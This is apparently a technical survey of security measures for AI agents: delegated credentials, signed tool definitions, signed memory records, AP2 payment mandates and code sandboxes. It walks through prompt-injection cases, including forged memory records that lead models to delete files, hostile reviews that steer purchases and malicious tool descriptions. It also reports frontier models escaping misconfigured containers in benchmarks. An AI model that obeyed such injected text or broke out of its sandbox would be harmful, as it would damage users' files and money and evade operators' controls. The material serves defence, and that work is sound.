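An agent with its own account can have fewer permissions than any employee. Administrators can suspend it without locking a person out, and the logs show which actions were its own. But anyone who can instruct the agent may be able to use its permissions. For example, a junior employee who can't issue refunds could ask an agent that can to issue one. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy. The server can prevent this by checking the requester's permissions as well as the agent's, as Microsoft's Azure agent does.

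An agent that acts under its user's identity can't exceed the user's rights, and the company's existing permissions apply without extra work. However, it may inherit far more access than the task needs, and the logs may not show whether the person or the agent acted. Dissanayaka argues that even here the agent should hold only part of the user's authority, for a limited time, and that the user should be able to withdraw it. OAuth records the user's consent once, but the agent may then make hundreds of calls the user never pictured, and a valid token can't show whether the user would still agree to them.

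In Claude Cowork, the virtual machine receives a token for one session with reduced rights, and Anthropic can revoke this token without revoking the user's. OAuth has a standard way to issue a token that names both the user and the program acting for them. A server that reads both names can limit the agent to actions that the user and the program are each allowed to take, and record both names in its log.

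The shop needs different arrangements for its two agents. Customers have no right to issue refunds, so the customer-service agent can't borrow that permission from them. It needs its own identity with permission to record refunds, and the customer's login should determine which orders it can touch. The employee's assistant should borrow the employee's existing permission to issue refunds, and can receive part of it for the length of a session.

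### Approving a tool and noticing changes

Version pinning is the simplest check for a tool installed on the user's machine. Whoever approves the tool records its exact version and a hash of its files, and the harness blocks the tool if the files change. For a remote tool, the client can inspect only the definition sent by the server, which contains a name, a description, the input format and sometimes the output format. The client can hash that definition and check on later visits whether it has changed, but the hash doesn't identify who wrote the definition.

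*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, an extension to MCP that adds a digital signature to address two attacks. In one, a malicious tool copies the name and description of a trusted tool. In the other, called a rug pull, a provider gets approval for a harmless tool and changes it later.

Under ETDI, the provider signs a definition containing the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version and required permissions. The client checks the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails. It asks for approval when it first encounters a tool, then stores the approved version and a hash of the definition's content. It asks again if the tool has a new version, or if the content has changed but the version number hasn't. It also logs the second case as tampering. Local policy determines whether the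 client allows, warns about or blocks an older version.

The signature makes simple impersonation impractical, provided the client has the right public key. ETDI suggests distributing keys with the application or through a trusted registry. If a registry is used, the defence also depends on whoever runs it.

ETDI is less effective against a provider that turns malicious. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool that starts searching the user's documents and uploading financial files while its version number stays at 1.0. They propose that the signed definition include a hash of the tool's interface with its backend, so that any change to it would require a new version. But a provider could add the document search without changing the interface, and the old signature would remain valid. The client would then have to stop the tool by enforcing the tool's approved permissions,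 which cover internet access and changing the wallpaper but not reading documents.

Re-approval also depends on someone reading the request. Users who accept more than nine in ten permission prompts will probably accept most tool updates too. Showing only what changed would help, and a company could have one administrator review updates for everyone. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that these requests are hard to design, and that their approach adds delay, requires key management and needs wide adoption. They published example code but no measurements. The changelog for the July 2026 version of MCP doesn't list signed tool definitions.

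### Tying an agent's credentials to its tools

ETDI checks each tool, but adding a genuine tool can also make an agent more dangerous. Suppose the shop authorises its refund agent to look up orders, issue refunds and run calculations, and a developer later connects an email tool. The agent can now send customer records outside the company, yet its OAuth token is still valid because the token does not record the agent's other tools.

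Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes a certificate that stops working when the agent's tools change. (This is Ziling Zhou, not Huijun Zhou, who led the survey of MCP servers.) The certificate contains one hash of the complete set of tools:

H = SHA-256(canonical{(id₁, v₁, h₁, P₁), …, (idₙ, vₙ, hₙ, Pₙ)})

For each tool, *id* is its name, *v* its version, *h* a hash of its code and *P* its permissions. "Canonical" means the software always writes the list in the same order and format. Before the agent can use a protected credential, a verifier recomputes the list's hash from the agent's current tools. If the result differs from the value in the certificate, the verifier refuses access until a person or organisation authorises the new set of tools. The list's hash excludes conversations and user preferences, so the agent can do its ordinary work without a new certificate.

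The certificate also names the agent's model and limits what the agent can delegate. An agent may issue a certificate to a second agent, but only one that has equal or tighter limits on access and allows less further delegation. The verifier checks every signature back to a trusted root. It also needs an accurate list of the current tools, so the software that supplies the list should be outside the agent's control.

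Zhou timed the individual operations on an Apple M2 computer and then tested the system in a group of five agents that made real calls to Claude.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Hash a set of 10 tools | 5.1 microseconds |
| Hash a set of 100 tools | 51.6 microseconds |
| Verify a chain of two signatures | 66.1 microseconds |
| Verify a chain of five signatures | 163.6 microseconds |
| All checks and logging for one MCP call | About 0.62 milliseconds, compared with 50–500 for a typical call |
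| All checks and logging for one run of the five agents | About 10 milliseconds in roughly 60 seconds |

The last figure is less than 0.02% of the running time, and writing the log accounted for 91% of it. A second version lets an agent prove facts about its certificate without revealing its full list of tools, which could suit companies that don't want to share that list with each other. Verification in this version takes 13.8 milliseconds, about 142 times as long as the basic check.

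The system raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs containing 630 tool calls. With only 90 runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.3% per run. The system also detected all seven staged attacks, while OAuth alone detected none. The certificate checks caught five of them, including an added tool, a replaced tool and a switch to a different model. Detecting the other two required the tamper-evident log or a rerun of the model.

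Zhou designed the attacks around the properties that the system checks, most of which OAuth wasn't designed to check. The comparison therefore supports the claim that OAuth doesn't detect changes in an agent's tools, but it doesn't measure how often real attackers would succeed. Nine further scenarios were automated tests of individual algorithms, which confirm that the code rejects the cases it was written to reject.

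Frequent updates create another difficulty. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 certificate operations a year. These operations take little computation, but reviewing 520 changes carefully takes people considerable effort. The proposed remedy includes automatic certificate renewal and approvals that cover a range of versions, such as any 2.x release of a search tool. Approving a range saves work because new releases within it are accepted without review.

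### A valid signature and a harmful result

For an open-source tool, Zhou's system hashes the source code, so changing the code changes the hash. For a closed tool, it can hash only the public description, which gives the name, version and format of the interface. The operator of a remote server can replace the code behind that description without changing the hash, and ETDI cannot detect such a replacement either.

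Zhou suggests detecting such changes by replaying recorded interactions and comparing the results. This can be difficult because a model may respond differently to the same prompt. In the paper's tests, which used settings meant to minimise randomness, the average character-by-character match between repeated responses ranged from 98.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 16.9% for Kimi K2.5. Live tools also make comparison harder because some results, such as a parcel's location, should change from day to day.

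Anthropic continually reviews the remote connectors in its own directory and advises treating any others as untrusted. Its engineers recommend first testing an unfamiliar tool with fake data in an environment where it can do little damage. This test may expose a tool that is already malicious, but not one that becomes malicious later.

Anthropic points out that pinning and signatures also don't catch prompt injection, because a genuine order tool can still return a delivery note containing malicious instructions. Signing the result would prove only that the order server sent the note, so the harness should keep the note labeled as untrusted, however well it has verified the server.

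## Signing requests and the user's permission

A valid access token shows that an agent may use a service, but not that anyone authorised a particular request. The shop employee's assistant, for example, might hold a token that lets it record refunds for an hour. The token is the same whether the assistant requests the $60 refund the employee wanted or follows instructions in a delivery note and requests $80. Tying the token to a key with DPoP doesn't solve this, because the client's signed statement doesn't cover the amount.

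Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, state the gap as a logical relation. For an agent *A* and a particular request *q*:

AuthN(A) ⇏ AuthZ(q)

The agent's identity and a record that a user delegated some power to it don't establish that a request is allowed, because permission may also depend on the resource, the circumstances, the current version of the policy and the time. The shop's policy gate can look up most of these facts in the shop's own database. A server that can't look them up needs evidence sent with the request.

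### A gate for records and deletions

In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) built a gate that uses such evidence within a single system. The agent in the tests manages files and reads records from a long-term memory. An attacker who can write to that memory might add a record containing a deletion order falsely attributed to an administrator. In one experiment, where the system prompt did not forbid deletion, GPT-5.1 called the deletion tool in all 150 trials with such a record.

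The gate checks records before the model reads them, and checks deletions before they run.

1. A program that writes a legitimate record adds a message authentication code, a time and a nonce.
2. Before the record enters the model's input, the gate checks all three. It rejects the record if the code is wrong, if the record is more than 300 seconds old or if its nonce has appeared before.
3. The software that runs the agent issues a capability token for any deletion it is willing to allow. The token permits one kind of action in one folder for a limited time, and the model never sees it.
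4. When the model requests a deletion, the gate compares the path in the call with the folder in the token, and refuses the call if they don't match or no token exists.

The 300-second limit suits a request that the agent should act on immediately, but a memory that stores a user's preferences for months would need a different rule.

Leong tested the gate with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a real directory, and compared its files before and after each trial.

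| Test | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Record signed with the wrong key | 150 | All rejected |
| Record altered after signing | 150 | All rejected |
| Genuine record, 400 seconds old | 150 | All rejected |
| Genuine record with a used nonce | 150 | All rejected |
| Text with no signature | 150 | All rejected |
| Genuine record requests a deletion, but no token exists | 150 | 123 attempts, none carried out |
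| Genuine record requests a deletion outside the token's folder | 108 | 86 attempts, none carried out |
| Deletion that the owner approved | 150 | Carried out in 120 |

The figure in the last row is low mostly because the test software cut off the models' answers at 500 tokens. With a limit of 4,096, the approved deletions went through in 144 of 150 trials.

Leong calls this a test of functional correctness, not an estimate of resistance to attackers who adapt. The gate rejected the 750 bad records using deterministic calculations, before any of them reached a model. Repeating such a calculation 150 times adds almost no evidence beyond the first run. The result shows that the code works as intended in the cases its author considered.

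Tests of this kind are still useful for finding bugs. An earlier version of the path check compared only the path's text with the permitted folder's name, so it would have allowed all 34 attempts to delete files through a link inside the folder that led outside it. The newer version follows the link first, and refused them all. Leong also found that the gate accepted a record dated ten minutes in the future, because the record's calculated age was negative and therefore below the limit. Only someone with the signing key could have made such a record, and Leong has since fixed the fault.

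The tests did not cover stolen keys or tokens, requests that arrive at the same moment, or data that the signing software and the tool interpret differently. The gate also has to check every source of outside text. If it checks only memory records, an attacker can put the same instruction in a tool's result. The October revision replaced the August version's headline results, which Leong says nobody should cite, and limited the claims about the gate to what the tests covered. The revision doesn't include code, so other researchers can't yet rerun the tests.

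A message authentication code is enough here because one operator controls both ends. An online purchase involves a shop, a card company and a bank. If they all shared a key, any of them could forge the customer's approval, so payments need digital signatures.

### A purchase the user approves on screen

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an open standard for purchases by agents. Google has since contributed AP2 for standardisation to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, according to Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer. Mastercard contributed a companion design, Verifiable Intent, which specifies how to record a user's permission so that shops, card networks and banks can each check it.

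AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is based on mandates, which are signed statements of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay for. A checkout mandate for the goods goes to the merchant, and a payment mandate for the money goes to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which holds the user's payment details. The designers assume nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat the shopping agent as a possible attacker.

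Suppose a user asks an agent for running shoes and is present to approve the purchase.

1. The agent fills a cart. The merchant returns a checkout that lists the items, the prices and the total, $115, and signs it.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a trusted surface, a screen that displays them to the user.
3. The user reads the details and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The software behind the screen signs both mandates and returns them to the agent.
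4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which checks the mandate and asks its payment processor to take the money.
6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

A language model may not run any part of the trusted surface. If a model controlled the screen, injected text could make it display a $12 pair of socks while the user signed for a $1,200 laptop. Ordinary code must perform every check AP2 requires, even if the company also uses a model to talk to customers. The trusted surface could be part of the shopping app, a separate wallet, or a feature of the phone or browser.

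One hash holds the purchase together:

h = SHA-256(signed checkout)

Both mandates contain *h*. If somebody adds a second pair of shoes or raises the price after the user approves, the new checkout has a different hash, so the old mandates don't match it. The hash also lets the payment companies confirm that a payment belongs to a particular cart without receiving the list of goods.

| Party | What it checks | What the check prevents |
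|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The checkout mandate's signature, and that its hash matches the latest checkout | The agent changes the cart after the user approved it |
| Credential provider, and the card network where one is involved | The payment mandate's signature and contents, before releasing a payment token | The agent changes the amount or the payee |
| Merchant's payment processor | That the token is for this checkout | Somebody uses the token to pay for a different cart |

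An attacker who can't forge a mandate might instead ask the merchant for an ordinary checkout, which doesn't require one. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which defines the messages that agents and merchants exchange while shopping, prevents this in its *AP2 Mandates Extension*. Once both sides have agreed to use AP2, neither may return to an unprotected checkout, and the merchant must refuse any order without a checkout mandate. The software acting for the user must also verify the merchant's signature before displaying the checkout.

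The documents for version 0.2 conflict on one detail of that signature. A hash can reveal predictable contents, because someone with the merchant's catalogue could hash every likely cart and look for a match. To prevent this, one AP2 document requires a signature method that includes fresh randomness. Another accepts any method, provided the checkout contains enough unpredictable data. According to UCP, its checkouts already have a unique identifier, which would satisfy the second rule but not the first. Until the documents are consistent, one company's software could reject signatures that another company considers valid.

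AP2 also lets either the user or the company that provides the agent sign the mandates. The user can sign directly with the key of a digital credential from a bank or another issuer. The company signs with its own key after its trusted surface has obtained the user's consent. Its signature proves only that the company vouched for that consent, so a merchant has to trust the company's software and its protection of the key.

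### Shoes under $120 while the user is away

The user may want the agent to wait for a sale and buy without asking again. The checkout doesn't exist yet, so the user approves a set of conditions instead. AP2 calls a mandate with conditions an "open" mandate and one for a specific purchase a "closed" mandate.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives an example with a $199 pair of trainers and a $200 limit. Suppose our user wants one pair of a certain running shoe in size 9, red or blue, for less than $120. The agent drafts two open mandates, and the user approves them on the trusted surface before leaving.

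The open checkout mandate lists the product numbers of the red and blue shoes, a quantity of one and the acceptable merchants. The open payment mandate lists the acceptable payees and sets a maximum of 11,999 cents. It also contains a hash of the open checkout mandate, so nobody can use the payment mandate to pay for something else. Both mandates contain an expiry time and the agent's public key.

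When the agent finds a suitable offer, it drafts closed mandates for that purchase, signs them with its private key, and presents them with the open mandates. The checkers confirm that the user (or the agent's provider) signed the conditions, that the signature on the purchase matches the key named in those conditions, and that the purchase meets them. A thief who copies the open mandates can't use them without the agent's private key.

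Suppose an approved merchant offers the red pair for $105 plus $8 delivery. Now suppose the pair costs $115 plus the same delivery charge, and the agent leaves out delivery when it compares the price with the limit.

| Check | $105 shoes, $113 in total | $115 shoes, $123 in total |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's signature matches the key in the open mandates | Pass | Pass |
| The merchant is on the user's list | Pass | Pass |
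| The cart contains one pair from the list | Pass | Pass |
| The payment is at most 11,999 cents | Pass: 11,300 | Fail: 12,300 |
| Result | The order goes through | The credential provider issues no token |

The agent has signed both purchases correctly. The second fails because the limit applies to the whole payment, and the credential provider checks the total against that limit without relying on the agent's judgement. If a checker finds a condition it doesn't recognise, it must treat that condition as failed. The merchant or credential provider can then ask the user to return and approve the purchase directly.

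The price limit is in the payment mandate, so the merchant doesn't have to learn that the user would have paid up to $119.99. The agent must also show each checker only the conditions that checker needs. If the user listed four merchants, the one that makes the sale sees its own name but not the other three.

The protection is weaker against duplicate purchases. Two separate $113 orders each meet every condition, although together they cost $226. AP2 forbids the agent to reuse an open mandate unless it has received a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. According to the documentation, code outside the model should enforce this rule. Credential providers, card networks and processors may also reject overlapping purchases, but they don't have to, so a duplicate could go through if the agent software has a bug. For recurring purchases, the user can sign a total budget and a maximum number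 of payments, and the checker must then track both.

An open mandate should also expire as soon as the task allows. The sample mandates in AP2's documentation last one hour, but a user waiting for a sale may need one that lasts several weeks, and a misled agent could spend the money at any time before it expires. Confusion over units could also cause errors, because the documentation defines the payment limit in whole cents but gives an example maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. Reading dollars as cents would block nearly every purchase, while reading cents as dollars would multiply the limit by 100.

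Version 0.2's conditions are narrow because they must be precise enough for software to check. The user can list product numbers but can't require "comfortable shoes for wide feet", so the agent has to turn that request into a list of products. If hostile text misleads the agent while it is drafting the list, the trusted surface will display the wrong shoes, and the user will have to notice the error.

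### Proving a limit without revealing it

AP2 can hide conditions that don't matter to a purchase, but a checker has to see any condition it evaluates. This could be a problem when a company's agent orders parts from a supplier. The supplier wants proof that the agent may place a $3,000 order, but the company doesn't want the supplier to learn that the agent could have spent $5,000.

In a proposal that first appeared in July 2026, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández address this with a zero-knowledge proof. Such a proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The checker receives a public statement:

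x = (id, h_q, h_c, pid, n, t)

Here *id* identifies the agent, *h_q* is a hash of the request, *h_c* is a hash of the circumstances and *pid* identifies the version of the policy. The last two values are a nonce and a time. The agent's side keeps its secret key and its private attributes, such as the $5,000 limit. It then proves that it has private data for which all of the following are true:

- the secret key belongs to *id*
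- the request produces the hash *h_q*
- the circumstances produce the hash *h_c*
- the policy allows this request, given the private attributes and the circumstances.

Each of these conditions prevents a kind of misuse. Without the condition on the request, for example, the agent could obtain a proof for a small order and attach it to a large one. A gateway still has to check the nonce and the time to stop replays.

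The researchers built a prototype of part of this design. It proves that an agent's plan satisfies a simple policy, and ties each proof to the agent and to a hash of the plan. It doesn't yet include the circumstances or the policy's version. The researchers measured its overhead in 20 runs on a desktop computer with an eight-core processor.

| Step | Average |
|---|---|
| Prepare the private data | 61.9 milliseconds |
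| Generate the proof | 351.9 milliseconds |
| Verify the proof | 309.4 milliseconds |
| Size of the proof | 805 bytes |

The three steps take about 0.72 seconds in total. The timings include starting a new program for each step, so a permanently running service should be faster. But the prototype's policy is very small, and generating a proof takes longer as the policy grows. An agent could save time by making one proof for a whole plan instead of one for every tool call, but it would then be more important to confirm that the agent followed the plan.

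The proof shows that the request in its statement satisfied the policy, but the software that carries out the request may do something different, or circumstances may change before it acts. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández regard this as an open problem that needs separate evidence from the machine that executes the request. Their system also needs a setup procedure that all parties trust, and any change to the policy means rebuilding the proof program. Nobody has independently audited the system. For most companies, it would be simpler to have the supplier accept a signed statement from the buyer that this particular order is authorised. That statement need not mention the agent's spending limit either. The zero-knowledge proof is more useful when the supplier wants evidence that the order satisfies an agreed policy, rather than the buyer's word.

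### What model providers sign

In all these designs, software around the model creates the signatures. Model providers also sign some of what their models produce, but for a different purpose. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares four providers' documentation as of 22 May 2026.

| Provider | What it signed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Blocks of the model's reasoning |
| Google | The model's reasoning and, for Gemini 3 models, its tool calls |
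| OpenAI | No tool calls, although it could force a call to match the declared format |
| AWS Bedrock | No individual calls, although it kept audit logs |

These signatures protect a conversation that passes back and forth between the provider and the customer's harness. After a tool runs, the harness sends the provider the result along with the model's earlier reasoning. The provider checks the signature on that reasoning to confirm that its own model wrote it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro returns an error if a required signature is missing.

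Ansari distinguishes this from provenance that an outsider can verify. The shop's refund server can't tell from the signatures whether the harness changed the model's $60 request to $600. To check, it would need a certificate linking each output to the input, the model and the protected hardware that ran the model. None of the four providers offered such certificates, and Ansari places them in a category that needs roughly five to ten more years of research.

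Ansari rates signed tool calls as deployable now because the existing signatures are in commercial use, but a second rater was more cautious. The disagreement is understandable, since a company that buys an agent today can't use those signatures to prove anything to a third party. It can instead have its own harness sign each call, as Saboo and Dong's refund agent does. This proves which system sent the call, but not whether the model or other software in that system chose the refund amount.

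### Bad choices within valid limits

All the signatures in the shoe example can be valid while the user gets a poor deal. Suppose one approved merchant sells the shoes for $89 including delivery and another for $113. A hostile product review persuades the agent that the cheaper merchant sells fakes, so it buys from the other one. The merchant's signature proves that the $113 offer was genuine and unchanged. The signature on the open mandates proves that the user, or a company vouching for the user, agreed to the limits. The agent's signature proves that the holder of its key accepted this offer. None of these signatures proves that the agent chose well, and signing a statement that it did would not make the statement true.

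AP2's documentation lists manipulated shopping decisions among the threats. The protocol accepts this risk and relies on the user's conditions to limit the loss. Here, those conditions capped any overpayment at $31.

Leong measured the same weakness in the file gate. In 42 trials, a correctly signed record contained a hostile instruction to delete files in a folder that the agent's token covered. The agent deleted files in 31 trials, or in 36 when the models had more room to answer. The gate worked as designed each time, because it checks only the call, and an attacker's instruction can lead to exactly the same call as the owner's.

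A signature is also imperfect evidence of consent. It can show that someone unlocked the phone and approved what was on the screen, but approval fatigue may also lead users to sign mandates without reading them carefully. Kaushik expects structured evidence of a user's intent to improve dispute resolution, and it should quickly settle whether a purchase was within the agreed limits. But if a hostile review misled the agent into a purchase within those limits, the mandate could hurt the user's case, because the merchant can produce the signed conditions and show that it met them. AP2's specification does not cover how disputes are handled.

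The user can reduce the risk by signing a narrower mandate. A mandate naming only the $89 merchant would have prevented the $24 overpayment. But the user would have had to find the cheapest merchant first, which was part of the agent's job.

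## Choosing an isolated place to run code

When the refund agent runs a Python script, the policy gate can check the call but not what the script does next. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that once a command starts another program, the application that checked the command can't observe or control that program. Attackers often exploit this by using a permitted tool to reach a restricted one. Limits on running code therefore have to come from the operating system or the hardware, where they apply to every process, no matter how it started.

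### From process sandboxes to virtual machines

The kernel is the core of an operating system. A program can do arithmetic on its own, but to open a file, send data or start another program, it must make a request, called a system call, to the kernel. A flaw in the kernel code that handles one of these requests may let a program take over the whole machine. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles the confined program's requests.

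A program in an operating-system process sandbox runs on the host's kernel, which blocks some of its requests. Claude Code uses Seatbelt for this on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The program works on the host's real files, but only in permitted folders.

A container gives a program its own view of the machine, with separate files, processes and network interfaces. On Linux, container software such as Docker also caps memory and processor use and blocks some system calls. In *Firecracker*, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) consider the system-call filter the most important of these protections. Blocking more calls exposes less of the kernel but breaks programs that need those calls. A trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation from 2015 needed 224.

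gVisor, which claude.ai uses to run code, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program and reimplements Linux's system calls. If the confined program requests its process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table without contacting the host. When the Sentry does need something from the host, it makes a limited request of its own from inside a restrictive sandbox. It never passes the program's request straight through, so a program can't use a kernel feature that gVisor lacks. According to gVisor's documentation, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel to break out, and the two share no code.

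A virtual machine runs its own kernel, and the processor's hardware helps isolate it from the host. A program that takes over this guest kernel must still get past the virtual machine monitor, the software that provides the guest's virtual disk and network card, to reach the host. A microVM uses a very small monitor, such as Firecracker, which Amazon built for its Lambda computing service. In 2020, Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for the general-purpose monitor QEMU. Firecracker left out features such as USB, sound and video, and could not boot Windows without significant changes. Less code usually means fewer flaws, but Firecracker also relies on the host's Linux kernel, including roughly 120,000 lines that manage virtual machines.

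A full virtual machine supports more operating systems and devices than a microVM, but it isn't necessarily more secure, because its monitor usually contains more code that could have flaws. The local version of Claude Cowork uses a full virtual machine with six main isolation mechanisms. Anthropic enforces two of them outside the guest kernel, so they would still work if the agent gained complete control inside the virtual machine.

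| Boundary | What the code shares with the host | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel and the real files in permitted folders | The host kernel |
| Container | The kernel and any folders the operator mounts | The host kernel, through separate views and a system-call filter |
| gVisor | The host kernel, but only through the Sentry's limited requests | The Sentry, backed by the host kernel's restrictions on it |
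| MicroVM | The hardware and a few virtual devices | The processor, the host kernel's virtualisation code and a small monitor |
| Full virtual machine | The hardware and usually more virtual devices | The same parts with a larger monitor |

All five share the processor, so none fully prevents attacks that infer secrets from the timing of its operations. Sources differ on where gVisor ranks. NVIDIA prefers full virtualisation and says gVisor may offer weaker guarantees, while gVisor's developers say their design keeps the security benefits of having two kernels. Neither gives measurements to settle this.

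### Choosing and configuring a boundary

Frontier models often escaped misconfigured containers in a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, according to its *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (2026). Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that a later model saturated the public test.

An operator should therefore not rely on a container alone when hostile text could steer a capable agent. A container may be enough to limit an agent's ordinary mistakes, but a gVisor sandbox or a virtual machine adds a second kernel that an attacker would have to get past. Amazon made a similar distinction in the first version of Lambda, which used containers to separate one customer's jobs from each other and virtual machines to separate customers.

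Any of these sandboxes allows whatever its operator permits, so its configuration matters. A virtual machine with write access to the shop's entire file server protects the host's kernel but not the shop's files. The operator should give the sandbox no administrative rights over the host, share only the folders the task needs and install security updates promptly.

The right choice also depends on the job. In the overview *Sandboxing and AI*, security engineer Kingscote (2026) suggests that ready-made sandboxes may be enough for local coding agents, while tests of hacking ability need several nested layers with monitoring throughout. The shop falls between these cases because its scripts only do arithmetic, but any customer can try to influence them. Running each customer's scripts in a new gVisor sandbox or microVM would protect the host and keep customers' data separate.

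### How Sandlock divides the work

Process sandboxes are still useful on a developer's computer, where an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes one that needs no administrator rights, disk image or virtual machine. The design separates rules that software can settle in advance from decisions that must wait until the program makes a request.

The folders a program may read or write are usually known before it starts. Sandlock passes rules like these to the kernel through Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts access to files and network ports. It also installs a filter that blocks certain system calls outright. The kernel enforces the rules and the filter on its own.

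Other decisions depend on details such as the address the program is trying to contact. In those cases the kernel pauses the program and sends the request to a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox. The supervisor can allow the request, refuse it or carry it out for the program. If the supervisor only approved an address, the program might change it before the kernel used it. Sandlock avoids this by copying the address, checking the copy and using the copy to make the connection itself. When it can't make a check safely, it refuses the request.

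The supervisor can also tighten the rules while the program runs. For example, an agent may need the network to install packages but not to run tests afterwards. The software that launched the sandbox can watch for the test program to start, then remove network access. The protection comes from removing the access, and Wang and Zheng warn against treating a program's name as a security check, because hostile code can rename a program.

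Sandlock can also split a task into stages and give each stage a different sandbox. One stage might read a private file without network access, while another uses the network but receives only what the first stage sends it. The kernel could then enforce the separation in designs like CaMeL, where one model reads untrusted text and another plans actions. Sandlock doesn't check the data passed between stages, so a misled stage can still send a false address to the next one.

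Wang and Zheng ran ten checks on Sandlock, covering file access, network connections, process counts and memory, and all gave the intended result. The checks confirm that the basic rules work but do not measure resistance to a determined attacker. Sandlock depends on the host kernel being sound and refuses to start if the kernel lacks the features it needs. Its memory and process limits are suited to stopping accidental overuse rather than deliberate attempts to exhaust the machine. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM for hostile code on a machine that several customers share.

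### What has to be inside

Many agent products sandbox only their shell commands. The operating system's limits then cover any child processes those commands start, but the product may run other code outside the sandbox. NVIDIA lists several examples:

- hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set events
- commands that start local MCP servers
- scripts in extensions and in skills, which are packaged instructions for an agent
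- file-editing and search tools that run separately from the shell

NVIDIA recommends running the entire development program, and everything it starts, inside the sandbox. It also advises operators to stop agents from editing the settings that control hooks and tool servers, even when those settings are in the project folder. Otherwise, an agent inside the sandbox might change a setting that later causes code to run outside it. NVIDIA advises against letting users approve exceptions, so a person would have to edit the settings files directly.

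Start-up needs particular care because a product may load a project's settings before its other protections are active. After fixing flaws in Claude Code that let code run before a developer had trusted a project, Anthropic advised other builders to treat opening a project like receiving a request from the internet.

Secrets and code from earlier tasks can also build up in a sandbox. NVIDIA suggests creating a new sandbox for each task or rebuilding a long-running one on a schedule, such as weekly. Both limit what an attacker could find if the agent is compromised later.

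Running an entire agent inside one isolation boundary can make it less reliable. Anthropic originally ran both Cowork's agent loop and its code execution in a virtual machine, so the whole product stopped working if the machine failed to start. Its engineers moved the loop outside but kept code execution inside, so Claude could still respond and help diagnose the fault. They judged the effect on security to be minimal because the virtual machine still restricted the code Claude ran.

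They also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, where the servers were harder to audit, updates could break their dependencies, and some could not reach the local programs they needed. Cowork now treats these servers like other software a user installs, and administrators decide which ones to allow. However, an ordinary local server has the same operating-system rights as the user who runs it, so even a server with a legitimate reason to run outside the agent's sandbox may need its own sandbox.

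### AgentBound's permissions for each server

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) puts each local MCP server in a separate container with its own permissions. The server comes with a manifest, a file that lists general capabilities such as reading files, using the network or recording from the microphone. Before the server runs, the user approves specific permissions within those capabilities, such as a particular folder or web address. The container blocks everything else, and the server's code doesn't have to change.

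Suppose an agent writes documentation using one server that reads source code and another that fetches web pages. A malicious tool description tells the agent to erase the code and send copies to an outside address. If the first server has read-only access to the code and the second can contact only the documentation website, both actions fail even if the agent follows the instructions.

Few developers will want to write manifests for every existing server, so Bühler and colleagues tested whether language models could write them. A smaller model drafted five manifests from each server's code and documentation, and a larger one combined the drafts. The researchers generated manifests for 296 of the most popular servers. They then asked the developers of 96 servers to review the results, and wrote their own manifests for 48 of those servers as a second check.

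| Check | Result | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' replies | 17 accepted and 4 rejected | 80.9% |
| Researchers' own manifests | 787 of 816 individual capability decisions matched | 96.4% |
| Researchers' own manifests, compared as a whole | 28 of 48 were identical | 58% |

The 80.9% figure is based on only 21 decisions, because 74% of developers didn't reply and a few were still discussing their manifests. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 60% to 92%, and the developers who replied may not be typical. The 96.4% figure comes from more data but includes many easy decisions, such as recognising that a database server doesn't need a camera. The 58% figure is more relevant to someone who wants to use a manifest without editing it.

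Most of the errors were on the safer side. Of the 29 mismatches, 23 were capabilities that the generated manifest left out, which would block some legitimate work. The other six would have granted access that the researchers thought unnecessary. No developer reported a missing capability, but the 23 omissions suggest that the manifests may still have been incomplete. Only one researcher wrote each comparison manifest, so the study doesn't show how often two people would agree.

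The general capabilities alone would not restrict most servers much. According to the generated manifests, 83% of the 296 servers needed outgoing network access, 80% needed environment variables and 74% needed to read files. Most of the protection therefore comes from the specific folders, variables and addresses that the user approves. Like other permission prompts, AgentBound protects users less if they approve requests without reading them.

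In security tests, AgentBound stopped all nine attacks that required access outside a server's permissions. It did not stop an attack in which a tool's description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments, because the payment server was allowed to send them. Nor did it stop an attack on a flaw in a server's database queries, because the server needed the database. Likewise, a container can restrict the shop's refund server to the order database, but the policy gate still has to check the refund amount.

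AgentBound relies on Docker and the host's kernel, so it has the usual limits of a container. A developer can use Sandlock similarly, by having a tool server run each call as a child process with its own restrictions. Neither method can confine a remote server, which runs on somebody else's computer.

### Giving the sandbox files

A sandboxed program usually needs some files from the host. The operator can make a host folder available inside a container or virtual machine by mounting it. The program can't reach other host folders, so mounting one project folder is safer than mounting a whole home directory, which may also contain passwords and keys.

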